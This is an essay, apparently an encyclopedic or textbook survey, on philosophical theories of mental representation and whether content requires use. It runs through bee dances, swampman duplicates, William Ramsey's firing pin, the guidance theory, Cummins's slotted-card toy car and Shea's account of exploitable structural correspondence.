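The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that such theories tie content too closely to success for content to explain success. We ordinarily say that someone found food *because* their belief was true, but that explanation seems empty if a true belief is by definition one that leads to success. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* argues that these theories do allow good explanations of this kind. The objection also seems weaker against Millikan's version, in which past successes determine what the dance means. It is then informative to learn that a follower found nectar today because today's dance was true.

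### Dretske's recruited indicators

Dretske began with the information a state carries. A state of type R *indicates* a condition C if, given the local circumstances, the probability of C when R occurs is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his example of a doorbell, whose ringing indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells. If doorbells were made of nuts, squirrels would ring them too, and the ringing would no longer indicate that a person was there.

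A state that indicates C never occurs without C, so indication cannot be wrong. Dretske therefore proposed, roughly, that R represents C if learning or natural selection recruited R to cause a movement because R indicated C. R then has the function of indicating C, which it can fail to perform.

Frank Ramsey's chicken can illustrate Dretske's theory. Suppose that a state of the chicken's visual system occurs only when a certain kind of caterpillar is in view. At first the state has no effect on what the chicken eats. After a few bad meals, the chicken learns to turn away whenever the state occurs. The state now represents the caterpillar, and if a twig later triggers it, the chicken has made a mistake. Before the learning, the state carried the same information but represented nothing, because on Dretske's theory carrying information is not enough for meaning.

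A probability of 1 is hard to achieve. If some foragers danced at the wrong angle while the dance was evolving, then dances didn't strictly indicate nectar, and selection couldn't have recruited them for indicating it. Millikan requires only that dances matched the location of nectar often enough for the followers to benefit. In 1988 Dretske also held that content explains behaviour only when it belongs to a state the animal acquired by learning. On that view, an innate response to the dance might involve content, but the content wouldn't explain why the follower flies where she does.

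### A dance that no bee follows

Suppose a forager finds a patch of clover and dances on a part of the comb where no other bee comes near. On the functional view, her dance still means that there is nectar in the clover's direction and at its distance. Selection favoured the dance because it sent bees to nectar, and like the blink reflex it keeps its function even when it achieves nothing. The dance also has meaning on the dispositional view, since bees would have flown to the clover if they had been nearby, but it has none on the present-use view, since no bee uses it.

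On the present-use view, a forager's dance at the wrong angle on the empty comb is not false, because it has no content. Oddly, the same movements become false if a follower arrives halfway through. Someone who thinks a mistake must mislead somebody might accept this. But the view has trouble even with a successful dance, because the follower flies out after she has stopped attending to the dancer, so the dance isn't steering her during the flight. A defender of the view has to say either that the dance has meaning only while it is changing the follower's brain, or that only her memory of it has meaning once she is in the air.

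If a disease left every forager in the hive able to dance but unable to follow a dance, the dances would keep their meaning on the functional view but lose it on the dispositional view. The two views disagree in the same way about the instruction whose circuit has burned out.

Millikan reports that a bee will not act on a dance that points to a place where she has found a large body of water. The natural explanation is that she ignores the dance because of where it would send her. Yet if we count only flight as use, the dance means nothing to her. Someone who counts internal processing as use can say that she uses the dance when her brain compares it with what she has learned about the area.

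### Nectar, food or calories

Bees that follow a dance succeed when there is nectar at the place they fly to. They also succeed when there is food or calories there, and in the past all three nearly always occurred together. Success therefore doesn't seem to determine which of the three the dance is about. The choice matters when only some of them are present. Experimenters often train bees to visit dishes of sugar water, and the bees dance when they return. These dances are false if their content is nectar, but true if it is food or calories. A dance for a flower whose nectar is poisonous to bees would be true if its content is nectar or calories, but false if it is food.

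The presence of oxygen at the clover is easier to exclude from the dance's content. A bee following the dance couldn't succeed without oxygen, but according to Millikan, the content includes only conditions that vary with the sign. The angle of the dance changes with the position of the nectar and not with the supply of oxygen.

Papineau narrows the content further by considering the specific job of each part of a system. The heart's job is to pump blood, and it has done that job even if the blood carries no oxygen because the lungs have failed. The followers' job is arguably to collect nectar, and they have done it even if the colony gets no energy from what they bring back. This counts against calories as the content, but it doesn't decide between nectar and food, since one could describe the job either way.

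Dretske faced a similar problem with certain ocean bacteria. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet can draw them upwards, which kills them. The bacteria have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske replied that a creature represents the more distant condition only if it can learn new ways of detecting it, because then no fixed list of nearer signals could be the content instead. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete by the time the creature dies, since learning stops then.

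Millikan's theory seems to do better here, because the bacteria benefited from the lack of oxygen, not from the magnetic field. But defining content by benefit can also give surprising results. In a story by Paul Pietroski, a mutation gives creatures called kimu a brain state that red things trigger. The kimu enjoy the sensation, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection preserves the mutation for that reason alone. Millikan's theory implies that the brain state means "no snorf here", not "red". Yet the kimu would eagerly approach a red flag planted among the snorf, and a kimu might never have seen a snorf. Millikan accepts this result and argues that what a state represents can differ from what triggers it, since an animal can represent something as food even though nutritional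 value is invisible.

There may also be no single right answer about what the dance means. If bees treat nectar, food and calories alike, its content may be no more precise than their behaviour, and no English word need match it exactly. The dance would then specify the place fairly precisely but what is there only vaguely. This is a problem for the view that use determines an exact content, but it doesn't undermine the claim that the dance must have a use to mean anything.

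### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, creates an exact physical copy of him. Suppose it creates a copy of a beehive instead. The copied bees dance, follow each other's dances and find nectar as well as the originals do. But natural selection did not produce them, so on the functional view their dances mean nothing, like the eight bits that an electrical disturbance left in location 9 of the invented computer. Many people find this hard to believe, because the two hives work in the same way. On the dispositional view, and on Frank Ramsey's formula, the copied dances have the same content as the originals.

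Some defenders of functional use accept that the copied dances are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their theories are usually meant to describe the real nature of content, not our everyday ability to recognise it. Someone can recognise water without knowing its chemistry, and a liquid could look like water without being water. Similarly, the copied hive's dances could seem meaningful without having meaning. Many philosophers who reject teleosemantics also accept that physical duplicates can differ in what their thoughts refer to, because reference may depend on a thinker's surroundings or past.

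Another reply is to define a part's function without reference to its history, as what it contributes to a complex activity of the whole system. The copied dances contribute to feeding the hive, so they have a function in this sense. But a part that can no longer make its contribution then seems to have no function, so it is difficult to say that it is malfunctioning. This matters because theories of content use functions partly to explain how a sign can be wrong.

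The copied hive would acquire a history over time. If it produced daughter colonies, and these survived because their bees followed dances to nectar, selection would begin to explain why the later bees dance. Their dances would then have content even on the functional view. Mendelovici thinks that selection makes true content too easy to acquire. If a sign that used to go with one property now reliably goes with another, and responding to it is still useful, selection will soon make the new property its content. A sign therefore can't stay useful, reliable and false for many generations. But some philosophers hold that nothing is really coloured, and that our experiences of colour are useful, reliable and always false. If Mendelovici is right, Millikan's theory rules this view out in advance. Yet whether tomatoes are really red seems to be a question about tomatoes and light, which a theory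 of meaning shouldn't settle.

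## The firing pin of a gun

When someone pulls the trigger of a loaded gun, a small metal rod called the firing pin strikes the cartridge and sets off the shot. The pin reliably moves when the trigger does, gunmakers designed it to do so, and its movement controls whether the gun fires. But nobody thinks this movement means anything to the gun.

William Ramsey (not the Frank Ramsey who wrote about the chicken and the caterpillar) uses the firing pin in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) to criticise the *receptor notion*, the idea that a nerve cell in an animal's visual system represents whatever reliably makes it fire. Gładziejewski sets out the argument in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*. Reliable connections are so common that, if they were enough for representation, nearly everything would represent something. Dretske therefore adds that the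 state must have a function because of the connection, but the firing pin has such a function too. A defender could also require that the state be useful because of the information it carries. William Ramsey replies that this information makes a difference only to someone who can work out what the state implies, as a driver can with a fuel gauge, and there is no such person inside the brain.

Dretske could object that the pin has only the function its makers gave it. *Representation Re-construed*, a reply to William Ramsey, agrees that it would be absurd to say firing pins represent anything, but points out that cognitive scientists don't generally say so. It proposes that only systems we construe as organisms have representations. Neither response is enough, because natural selection has also produced parts of organisms that merely pass on an effect, such as the motoneurons that Ward calls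 triggers.

The firing pin example is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain meaning by use alone, but like the Chinese Room, it does not refute the use requirement.

### The job description challenge

In *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of his book, William Ramsey requires a theory of inner representation to explain what a state does that makes it a representation. He calls this the *job description challenge*. If a biologist claims that an organ is a pump but can say only that it absorbs a chemical, the description fits a sponge, since a pump has to move something from one place to another. Similarly, a state that only passes on an effect is a relay, even if scientists call it a representation.

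Explaining where a state gets its content doesn't meet this challenge. A compass needle indicates north because its position depends on the earth's magnetic field. Someone could fully understand this without knowing that people use compasses to find their way, and so without knowing what makes the needle a representation.

William Ramsey also thinks that representations need a use. Driftwood that happens to spell "uninhabited beach" represents nothing until someone uses it. But a theory of the mind can't explain inner signs by putting a second mind inside the first to read them. He thinks Millikan comes too close to this, because she doesn't explain in enough detail how one part of a brain can be a consumer of signs from another. Dretske does explain what the inner states in his theory do, but William Ramsey thinks they do nothing that we would recognise as representing.

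Newell's 1980 definition of designation has a similar fault. Like his earlier one with Simon, it relies on behaviour that depends on the designated object. William Ramsey points out that his digestion sometimes takes a cold beer as input, and how it then behaves depends on what he has already eaten. The definition therefore implies that the beer designates his earlier meal.

He looks at what a state does and asks whether we would naturally call it representing. He admits that this is a judgement call, but he offers no definition because he doubts that the ordinary concept of representation has one. The method works well for firing pins and beer, where almost everyone agrees, but less well for the brains of simple animals, where intuitions differ.

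### The guidance theory

Rosenberg and Anderson (2004), in *A Brief Introduction to the Guidance Theory of Representation*, also start from what representations do, and answer that they guide action. On their theory, an inner state T represents an entity E for a subject S in circumstances C if and only if S standardly uses T to guide its actions with respect to E in C. They define the terms roughly as follows:

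- T *guides* S if S's motor systems and rational control processes can use T's features to choose between actions, or between ways of carrying them out.
- S *standardly uses* T if S has a lasting conscious preference, or a conditioned reflex, to use T in this way in C.
- An *action* is a movement that feedback can adjust, or a mental process under S's control whose results help to direct movements.
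- S acts *with respect to* E if E is what S is trying to change or control, or if S acts as it does because it assumes that it has information about E.

S can "assume" something without a further representation, which would itself need explaining. Rosenberg and Anderson show this with the example of a computer printing a document. The computer reads a string of characters on its disk and uses it to choose a printer. The computer stores no statement that the string is about a printer. The assumption lies in how the computer works, including when it reads the string and what it does next. The string would represent the printer even if a random number generator had produced it and it happened to work.

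A gun has no goals and can't adjust its shot in response to feedback, so these definitions exclude it. They don't require S to be currently using T, since a preference or a reflex can be inactive. The theory is therefore a dispositional account of use.

In *Representation, evolution, and embodiment*, Anderson applies the theory to an imaginary frog whose brain shows one pattern of activity when it sees a gnat and another when it sees a moth. If the frog catches both insects in the same way, and the difference between the patterns affects nothing else, then both patterns mean "gnat or moth". If the frog doesn't use the patterns at all, they mean nothing to it, although a scientist could still use them to tell which insect was there. Anderson adds that use can be sufficient for representation as well as necessary.

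According to the guidance theory, a representation is in error, for a given action, if the action would fail because the representation attributes a property to E that E doesn't have. In *Affordances and Intentionality*, Anderson and Chemero (2009) suppose that the last four characters of the string make the computer tell the printer to staple the pages, but the printer has no stapler. The string is then wrong about the printer even before anyone prints anything, because the definition concerns what *would* happen.

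On this theory, S can act with respect to something that has no effect on S. A child may go to bed early on Christmas Eve so that Santa Claus will bring presents. Santa can't cause anything, but he is part of her reason for going to bed. Someone doing arithmetic on paper looks at the numerals but keeps track of the numbers, because the rules of arithmetic make the numerals vary with facts about the numbers. *Content and action*, a longer 2004 paper by Rosenberg and Anderson, treats fictional and abstract objects as test cases for the theory.

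Unlike Sloman's simple causal definitions, the theory can thus cover things that no symbol could make a machine act on. But the Santa example depends on what counts as the child's reason. Rosenberg and Anderson connect reasons with the standards we use to interpret behaviour as rational, and leave open what those standards are. If an observer's standards help determine the child's reason, they may also help determine what her inner states are about. It would then be hard to show, using the theory, that the content of those states is entirely her own.

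Unlike Millikan, Rosenberg and Anderson don't require a history of natural selection. They hold that a system can represent even when it does something selection didn't favour it for, or malfunctions in a lucky way. So the copied bees' lack of a history wouldn't prevent their brain states from representing flowers. The theory still requires purposes, since an action can't fail unless it was supposed to achieve something. But these purposes can be the subject's own, such as keeping its body in a stable condition or seeking pleasure.

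### Roberts's objections

Roberts (2009) argues in *Guidance, Selection, and Representation* that perception can be wrong even when action succeeds. His example is the Titchener illusion, in which a disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than an equal disc surrounded by large ones. In a 1995 experiment, Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale told people to pick up the left disc if they thought the two discs were the same size, and the right disc if they thought the sizes differed. People's choices showed that the illusion had fooled them, but as they reached out, their fingers opened to fit the disc's real size.

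Anderson and Chemero reply that the participants performed two actions, a choice guided by a wrong representation and a grasp guided by a correct one. They concede that the word "think" in the instructions confuses matters, because a participant who thought the sizes differed and took the right-hand disc did as instructed. But if the experimenters had asked for the larger disc, the choice would have failed. Anderson and Chemero say a real counterexample would be a representation that is wrong even though every action it supports would succeed.

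The colour experiences that Mendelovici discusses may be such a case. A shopper's experience of a tomato as red may be false and still help her choose a ripe one. Rosenberg and Anderson also say that a mental process fails if it confirms a mistaken representation. The shopper's judgement that the tomato is red would then fail, but only if something else had already shown that her experience was mistaken. The guidance theory thus seems to have the same difficulty that Mendelovici finds in Millikan's theory.

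Roberts also argues that the theory leaves content too vague. When a frog snaps at a fly, its brain state might represent a fly or a black speck. Anderson and Chemero answer that the state represents whatever the frog is trying to catch, and that the content isn't vague just because this thing can be described in several ways. The best description depends on all the actions the state would guide, and scientists may never be able to determine it. This reply explains which thing the frog represents, but not what the frog represents it *as*, which was also the difficulty with nectar, food and calories.

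Roberts's last objection concerns a red-seeking animal much like Pietroski's kimu. The animal is guided by red rocks, trees and voles, so the guidance theory seems to imply that it represents rocks, trees and voles, even though it can't tell them apart. Anderson and Chemero reply that its actions are directed at the colour, not at the objects that have it. The guidance theory therefore gives the natural answer, "red", whereas Millikan's gives "no snorf here".

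Roberts proposes that representations help an animal select its actions rather than guide them. He says they depict *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that the animal's surroundings present for its plans. For example, stairs afford climbing to a person if each step is lower than about 0.87 times the person's leg length. Anderson and Chemero object that animals simply perceive affordances, and that representations of them add an unnecessary layer between the animal and the world.

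### Does guidance need a second factor?

Anderson and Chemero also say that not everything that guides action is a representation. Gładziejewski argues that the guidance theory doesn't explain what else is needed for something to be one.

Some cells in a real frog's brain respond to flies and make the frog flick its tongue at them. Rosenberg and Anderson count the cells' activity as a representation, partly because the usual stimulus and response don't always go together. For example, bits of paper also set off the cells. And if surgeons remove the relevant area on one side of the brain, nerve fibres from the eye grow into the other side, and the frog then snaps at the mirror image of the fly's position. Gładziejewski replies that paper and flies both look small, dark and moving, and that one can also make a light switch or a tap work the wrong way round. He concludes that the cells are links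 in a causal chain, like the firing pin. Even Chemero doubts that frogs represent flies.

The frog's cells differ from a firing pin in that they affect where the tongue goes, not only whether it moves. But Sloman's card-sorter also sends cards to different places, and it understands nothing, so this difference doesn't seem to be enough for meaning.

Gładziejewski makes a similar objection to *interactivism*, the philosopher Mark Bickhard's theory. Bickhard starts from the fact that living things have to keep themselves alive. A bacterium does so by swimming when it is moving towards more sugar and tumbling when it is moving towards less. In more complex organisms, inner states indicate which actions are possible. Each action succeeds only under certain conditions, and for Bickhard these conditions are the content of the state that indicates the action. An animal can discover that its representation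 was wrong when the action fails, without comparing it with the world.

Gładziejewski thinks this only redescribes the fact that actions have conditions for success. A failed action reveals a false representation only if a representation was guiding it. He cites a computer simulation by Randall Beer (2003) in which a creature evolved to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Beer found no inner states that correlated systematically with either shape, and concluded that the creature had no representations. However, its network contains patterns of activity that precede catching or avoiding and can lead to them, so Bickhard's theory seems to imply that the creature has representations. Bickhard could accept this, but Gładziejewski thinks the word "representation" would then be too broad to explain anything.

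Gładziejewski's own proposal adds a second factor. Three people have to cross an unfamiliar city. One follows a local, another follows a trail of red balls, and the third uses a map. All three have a guide, but Gładziejewski holds that only the map is a representation, because it works by resembling the streets in structure. If it matched the streets less well, its user would be more likely to get lost. On his account, a representation must guide action, and its success must depend on a structural correspondence with what it represents.

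This excludes the firing pin, but it also seems to exclude CLEAR 20, whose bits have no structure in common with clearing a memory location. Anyone who thinks machine code means something to the processor will find the theory too strict. Morgan (2014), in *Representations gone mental*, thinks structural correspondence is too weak to explain what makes a representation mental, because even plants contain structural representations. Neither problem threatens the use requirement, since Gładziejewski still requires representations to guide action.

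### The queen that comes out early

Behaviour can also follow a pattern that no symbol in the system describes. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) discusses Dennett's example of a programmer who said of a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early".

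Cummins describes several ways this could happen. In one, the program considers its pieces from least to most valuable, and turns to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move for the others. Its designers, thinking mainly of later in the game, made it favour aggressive moves. Few such moves are possible early on, so the program soon rejects its other pieces and moves the queen.

The opponents might also be part of the cause. If the program tries to control the centre of the board with poor tactics, good players may respond in ways that leave the queen as the only piece able to protect its knights. Cummins compares this with directions to his house that mention only turnings and parked cars. They lead to the house, but nobody could work out from them where it is without using a map or walking through the streets.

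Alternatively, the program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that the chess player, the system that results from running the program, would then believe that it should deploy its queen early. It would carry out the rule as a rubber band stretches when pulled. The rule would count as a belief only if the chess player could use it as a premise in reasoning and revise it in the light of evidence. The interpreter, the software that runs the program, does read the instruction. Sloman's view that an instruction means something to the machine that executes it is therefore compatible with Cummins's view that it means nothing to the chess player.

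The early queen is also compatible with the use requirement, which doesn't say that every pattern in behaviour comes from a sign. A counterexample would have to be a sign that means something to a system that has no use for it. But the example makes it harder to show that a system is using a particular sign, since the behaviour may occur without one. Even changing an inner state and seeing the behaviour change may not be enough to show this. If a programmer reduced the value the program places on aggressive moves, the program might stop bringing its queen out early, although the number the programmer changed was about aggression, not the queen.

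## A toy car steered by a slotted card

The chess program brought its queen out early, although nothing in it meant that it should. A toy car that Cummins described in 1996 raises the opposite possibility, that a sign can have content that never shows in the system's behaviour. As Shea (2018) explains in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, the car gets through a maze without a driver or any way of detecting the walls. A card with a long slit in it runs through the car, and a pin sits in the slit. As the car rolls forward, cog wheels on its rear axle pull the card past the pin. Where the slit lies to the right or left of the card's centre line, it moves the pin to that side, and the pin turns the wheels the same way. If the bends in the slit match those in the maze, the car reaches the end without hitting the sides.

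In an invented example, the maze begins with a straight stretch of 100 centimetres, curves right through 90 degrees over the next 60 centimetres, and ends with a straight stretch of 140 centimetres. The cogs pull 1 centimetre of card past the pin for every 10 centimetres the car travels. Over those 10 centimetres, the car turns 3 degrees for each millimetre the slit lies off centre. The slit therefore follows the centre line for 10 centimetres, lies 5 millimetres to the right for the next 6 centimetres, and returns to the centre for the last 14. In the bend, the car turns 5 × 3 = 15 degrees for each centimetre of card, and 6 × 15 = 90 degrees altogether.

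If the slit lay 4 millimetres further to the right, the car would turn 6 × 12 = 72 degrees and run into the outer wall. It would also hit the wall if someone put it down 20 centimetres too far forward, because it would start turning 20 centimetres too late. The card seems to meet Gładziejewski's two conditions for a representation, because it guides the car and the car's success depends on how well the slit matches the maze.

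### What the car can't get out of the card

A person could learn more from the card than the car uses. The slit is 30 centimetres long, so the route is 3 metres long. The card also shows the way back. If someone turned it round so that its far end went in first, the bend would come after 14 centimetres and on the left, which is correct for the return journey. A person could also use geometry to work out that the finish is about 2.25 metres from the start in a straight line. But the car has no part that measures the whole slit, turns the card round or does geometry.

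On the present-use view, only the part of the slit at the pin means anything to the car at a given moment. On the dispositional view, the whole slit has meaning throughout the journey, because each part would steer the car when it reached the pin. But nothing the car is disposed to do depends on the route's total length, so the length does not seem to be part of what the card means to the car. The functional-use view gives the same result as the dispositional view if the maker cut the slit only to steer the car. On the usability view, the card might also represent the way back to the car, since a simple device could turn the card round at the finish.

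Cummins would include all of it. For him, anything whose structure matches the structure of something else represents that thing. The length of the route is then part of the card's content, but it is unexploited content, because the car can't use it.

### The argument from learning

Suppose someone builds a better car that can wind the card through before setting off. Its battery runs flat if it drives fast for too long. By trial and error, the car learns to drive slowly whenever winding the card takes many turns of the cogs. It has learned to use the card's length, although the card is the same as before.

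Cases like this suggest an argument against theories that derive content from use. Cummins and four co-authors argue in *Representation and unexploited content* that an adequate theory must allow for unexploited content. With learning as the reason, the argument has five steps:

1. A system can learn to exploit something in its representations that it couldn't exploit before.
2. This learning changes the system, not the representation.
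3. The representation therefore already had the content that the system learned to exploit.
4. Theories that derive content from use imply that it had no such content before the learning.
5. Those theories are therefore wrong.

The 2006 paper is about teleosemantics, but its argument, if sound, also refutes the dispositional view, because the car wasn't disposed to slow down for a long card until it learned to. The argument doesn't refute the usability view, which can count abilities the car could acquire.

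The paper suggests that philosophers have overlooked unexploited content partly because they confuse representing with indicating. A detector indicates something by responding to it. Cummins says, in a passage Millikan quotes in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, that detectors for different things might all do the same thing, because the simplest ones "just 'light up'". A smoke detector and a frost detector could have identical red lights. Unlike the slit, the light has no structure that matches what it stands for, so it contains nothing more for anyone to learn to use. Someone who thinks every inner sign works like a warning light will therefore not expect a sign to contain more than its user has found in it.

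Indicators may still help to produce representations. Martin Roth, a co-author, suggested in a comment on the blog post *A Lesson from a Vision Scientist* that some cells in the visual cortex do this by helping to build visual images. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered these cells, which respond to edges at particular angles. An image built from many such responses could show that two edges are parallel, even if no single cell responds to parallel edges.

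The paper also blames a tendency to think of representation as reference. The name "Chicago" refers to a city, but nobody could learn the layout of its streets by studying the name. People can study a street map for years and still find new routes on it.

### Correspondences are too easy to find

If matching something in structure is enough to represent it, then nearly everything represents nearly everything else. Shea shows why with a definition. Let V be a relation between signs and H a relation between things in the world. V corresponds to H if there is a function f that assigns a thing to each sign, so that for any two signs *a* and *b*:

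V(*a*, *b*) if and only if H(f(*a*), f(*b*)).

V could be "is 1 centimetre further along the card than" and H "is 10 centimetres further along the track than". This correspondence is useful, but the definition also allows useless ones. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually found higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes. We could define a relation V that pairs the eagle call with the leopard call, the leopard call with the snake call, and the eagle call with the snake call, and includes no other pairs. V corresponds perfectly to "is found higher than", but only because we chose the pairs to match. Nothing suggests that the monkeys learn anything about height from the calls.

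We can do the same with any two collections of the same size. Shea points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded in structure to the towns, rivers and mountains of India before the British surveyed the country. The Survey of India was still a great achievement, because it produced a map with distances that people could easily read and that corresponded to distances that mattered to them. Shea thinks that allowing only natural relations, and not arbitrary lists of pairs, would exclude too much besides the pebbles and would still need a justification.

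Cummins accepts that representation is everywhere. According to Yates's (2012) review of *The World in the Head*, Cummins thinks this is a problem only for people who confuse a representation's content with its target, the thing it is supposed to represent on a given occasion. The card may match the ups and downs of a share price as well as it matches the maze, but only a mismatch with the maze counts as an error, because the maze is its target. Use is relevant to the target, since a mechanism has the function of representing a target if its ability to do so helps to explain something the whole system can do. In *Conceptual role semantics and the explanatory role of content*, Cummins (1992) had already separated the problem of targets from the problem of representation, and thought that a theory based on a sign's role in thought was plausible for targets.

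Millikan objects that one needs a rule for reading the representation as well as knowledge of its target, and there are indefinitely many such rules. Her example is a chess program's inner representation of the current position, which could represent any position under a suitable rule. The same is true of the card. It is correct for this maze if "right of centre" means a right-hand bend, but if it means a left-hand bend, the card is correct for the maze's mirror image instead. The car's steering follows the first rule, but Cummins can't appeal to this if content doesn't depend on how the user reads the representation.

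In Millikan's theory, a sign has content only under the rule that natural selection or learning has designed its consumer to follow. She finds it peculiar that Cummins bases a sign's target on its intended use but ignores how that use is supposed to work. On his view, a representation could be correct even if the system broke down trying to use it, for instance because the representation was upside down. Cummins's view is less strange in everyday cases. If a hiker gets lost because she held an accurate map upside down, we blame her, not the map. But people established the conventions for reading maps by using maps.

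Millikan also thinks Cummins is wrong to look for structure in the relations between parts of a single representation, such as points along the slit. She argues that a sign with little inner structure can belong to a scheme in which the relations *between* signs match relations in the world. If a bee rotates her dance 20 degrees clockwise, the nectar direction it represents also rotates 20 degrees clockwise. Similarly, "John loves Jane" differs from "June loves John" in ways that match differences between the two situations. Cummins denies that sentences represent in his sense, because convention gives them their meaning.

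Cummins's position may be closer to the use requirement than it first appears. As Millikan interprets him, a matching structure isn't *about* anything until a system applies it to a target. A card left in a drawer, which nobody intends for any maze, would match countless things but be about none of them. Once the car used the card for the maze, the card would be about the maze. It could then be right or wrong even about features the car ignores, so its content could go beyond its use.

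### Shea's test for which correspondences count

Shea gives a different answer to the problem of the pebbles. He calls a correspondence *exploitable* by a system if two conditions hold:

- The system's processing is systematically sensitive to the relation between the signs.
- The corresponding things and relation in the world matter to the system, given the tasks it performs.

The correspondence is *exploited* if it also helps to explain directly how the system performs those tasks. When it does, the relation between the signs represents the relation in the world. The calls' invented relation fails this test because the vervets respond to the sound of the call they hear without comparing it with the other calls. The pebbles' arrangement fails because the British had no ready way to use it.

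Shea counts a result as a system's task only if the system achieves it from a range of starting points and in a range of conditions. The result must also have a suitable history, such as natural selection or learning from feedback, or someone must have designed the system to achieve it. Sánchez, in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, interprets the requirement that the system succeed in a range of conditions as an attempt to meet William Ramsey's job description challenge by limiting which behaviour calls for a representational explanation.

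Cummins's car doesn't meet these conditions as he described it, so Shea also supposes that someone designed it to reach the end of the track, and that it has a mechanism for setting the pin at the right point on the card wherever the car starts. In the example above, a car placed 50 centimetres into the maze would start with the pin 5 centimetres along the slit. The car can then keep track of its position, because how far the cogs turn correlates with how far it has travelled. The pin's position along the card represents where the car is, and its position across the card is an instruction about how to steer there. The slit therefore has both descriptive and directive content.

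If the car instead detected its location all the time, it wouldn't be exploiting the correspondence, even if it followed the same path. For example, it might read numbered signs on the walls and look up the matching numbered strip of card. The car would steer just as well if someone cut the strips apart and shuffled them, because the distances between them wouldn't matter. Two cars can contain cards with the same structure and behave in the same way, while only one uses that structure.

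Shea likewise doesn't count the bee dance as a structural representation, because the bees that follow it make no use of the relations between dances. The dance still has content in his theory, because bees use the fact that each dance corresponds to a direction. The orderly relation between dances and directions also means a slightly inaccurate dance still sends bees roughly the right way. But Shea distinguishes this kind of organisation from a structure that an animal uses on a single occasion.

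Shea doesn't discuss the length of the car's route, but his conditions seem to exclude it from the card's content. The original car responds to each short movement along the card, and nothing in it responds to the distance between the two ends.

### Usable structure before learning

Shea's theory also provides a reply to the argument from learning. Before the better car learned to adjust its speed, the card's length already matched the length of the route, and the car could learn to use that match. Shea calls such a correspondence *potentially exploitable*, which is a matter of degree because some correspondences are easier to start using than others. On this view, learning turned a usable structure into content, so step 3 of the argument doesn't follow. Similarly, a stone that is hard and heavy enough to drive in tent pegs isn't a hammer before anyone uses it.

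Step 2 isn't always true either. Shea gives the example of a child learning to count. At first, "one", "two" and "three" are just sounds to her, and it has no significance for her that one way of ordering them matches the order of the numbers. After she has learned the sequence by heart, thinking of one word tends to bring the next to mind, and she can use this connection to count. Learning creates the relation between the signs instead of discovering it. The same happens with place cells, whose connections form as a rat explores.

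Defenders of Cummins can reply that the car is different, since the card doesn't change. They can also say that the match between the card and the route explains why the car was *able* to learn. Shea can accept this explanation, because he agrees that the match was there. He and Cummins's defenders disagree about whether to call the match content before the car can use it. If content is supposed to explain what a system does, this disagreement is about more than terminology, because the card's length explained nothing about the original car's behaviour.

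### Does content depend on success?

Shea's test relies on the idea that representations explain success. Rupert (2021), in a commentary that shares its main title, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, with Shea's book, argues that cognitive science instead looks for the processes behind patterns of behaviour that we wouldn't expect by chance. For example, people who have read a page write answers related to the text. Psychologists don't need to explain a wrong answer as a failure, even if we call it one, just as meteorologists don't explain hurricanes as failures.

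Rupert adds cases where it is hard to say what would count as success. One patient has delusions of grandeur, and another believes he is dead. People who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to name pieces of furniture. Psychologists would probably explain these cases with representations. Shea could define success by the person's own goals, but Rupert replies that goals already have content, which the theory was supposed to explain. Defining success by biological needs such as food and shelter doesn't help much with cases like doodling on a notebook.

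Suppose nobody ever makes a card that works, and one badly cut card steers the car into the same wall every time. The shape of its slit explains where the car crashes as fully as it would explain a successful journey. If Rupert is right, the lack of success is no reason to deny that the card has content. But in all his examples the sign affects what someone does or says. His criticism therefore counts against requiring success for content, and doesn't support the view that there can be content a system doesn't use. He also thinks much of Shea's theory could survive without its emphasis on success.

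Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, questions the word "directly" in Shea's test. If the car's rear axle turns once every 10 centimetres, then each centimetre of card corresponds both to 10 centimetres of track and to one turn of the axle. Shea would choose the track, because the axle's turns explain how the car gets through the maze only if we add that each turn moves the car 10 centimetres. Egan argues that preferring the explanation with fewer facts is a matter of convenience. Both correspondences are real, and the car relies on both.

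Shea replies that whether one thing explains another is an objective matter, and that every science assumes this. If Egan is right, Shea's theory needs an observer to choose between correspondences, which it was meant to avoid. Egan doesn't mind this, because she thinks that describing inner states as having content is a useful shorthand for facts about correspondences and tasks, and that those facts provide the whole explanation. If so, the difference between what the card means to the car and what it means to us would matter much less than either Cummins or Shea supposes.

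### A spare piece of slit

Suppose the maker cut the slit 5 centimetres too long, and a barrier stops the car at the finish before the extra part reaches the pin. The extra length never affects the original car. But the better car takes the route to be 3.5 metres long instead of 3, so it drives more slowly than necessary.

Cummins can say that the card was always inaccurate about the length, and that this existing mistake merely caused trouble for the better car. Defenders of Shea's view have to say that the card wasn't wrong about the length while only the original car used it. This sounds odd, since anyone could have compared the card with a plan of the maze and seen that they didn't match. But nobody would call a stick 35 centimetres long mistaken, even though it doesn't match the plan either.

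Theories that require a history of success also imply that a symbol has no content at first. When the better car first happens to slow down for a long card and finishes with power to spare, the card's length has no such history, so its content can't explain that first success, only later ones. The dispositional view gives the length content as soon as the car would slow down because of it, but implies that adjusting the car can change what an untouched card means.

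The no-use view avoids these results only by accepting that the card also represents share prices and mirror-image mazes, or by finding some other way to choose a rule for reading it. The most natural way is to take the rule from how the car does use the card. The steering shows that a centimetre of slit stands for 10 centimetres of track and that "right" means right. Under this rule, adding up the distances that the car already uses one at a time gives the length of the route, and the spare 5 centimetres are a mistake even if no car ever measures them.

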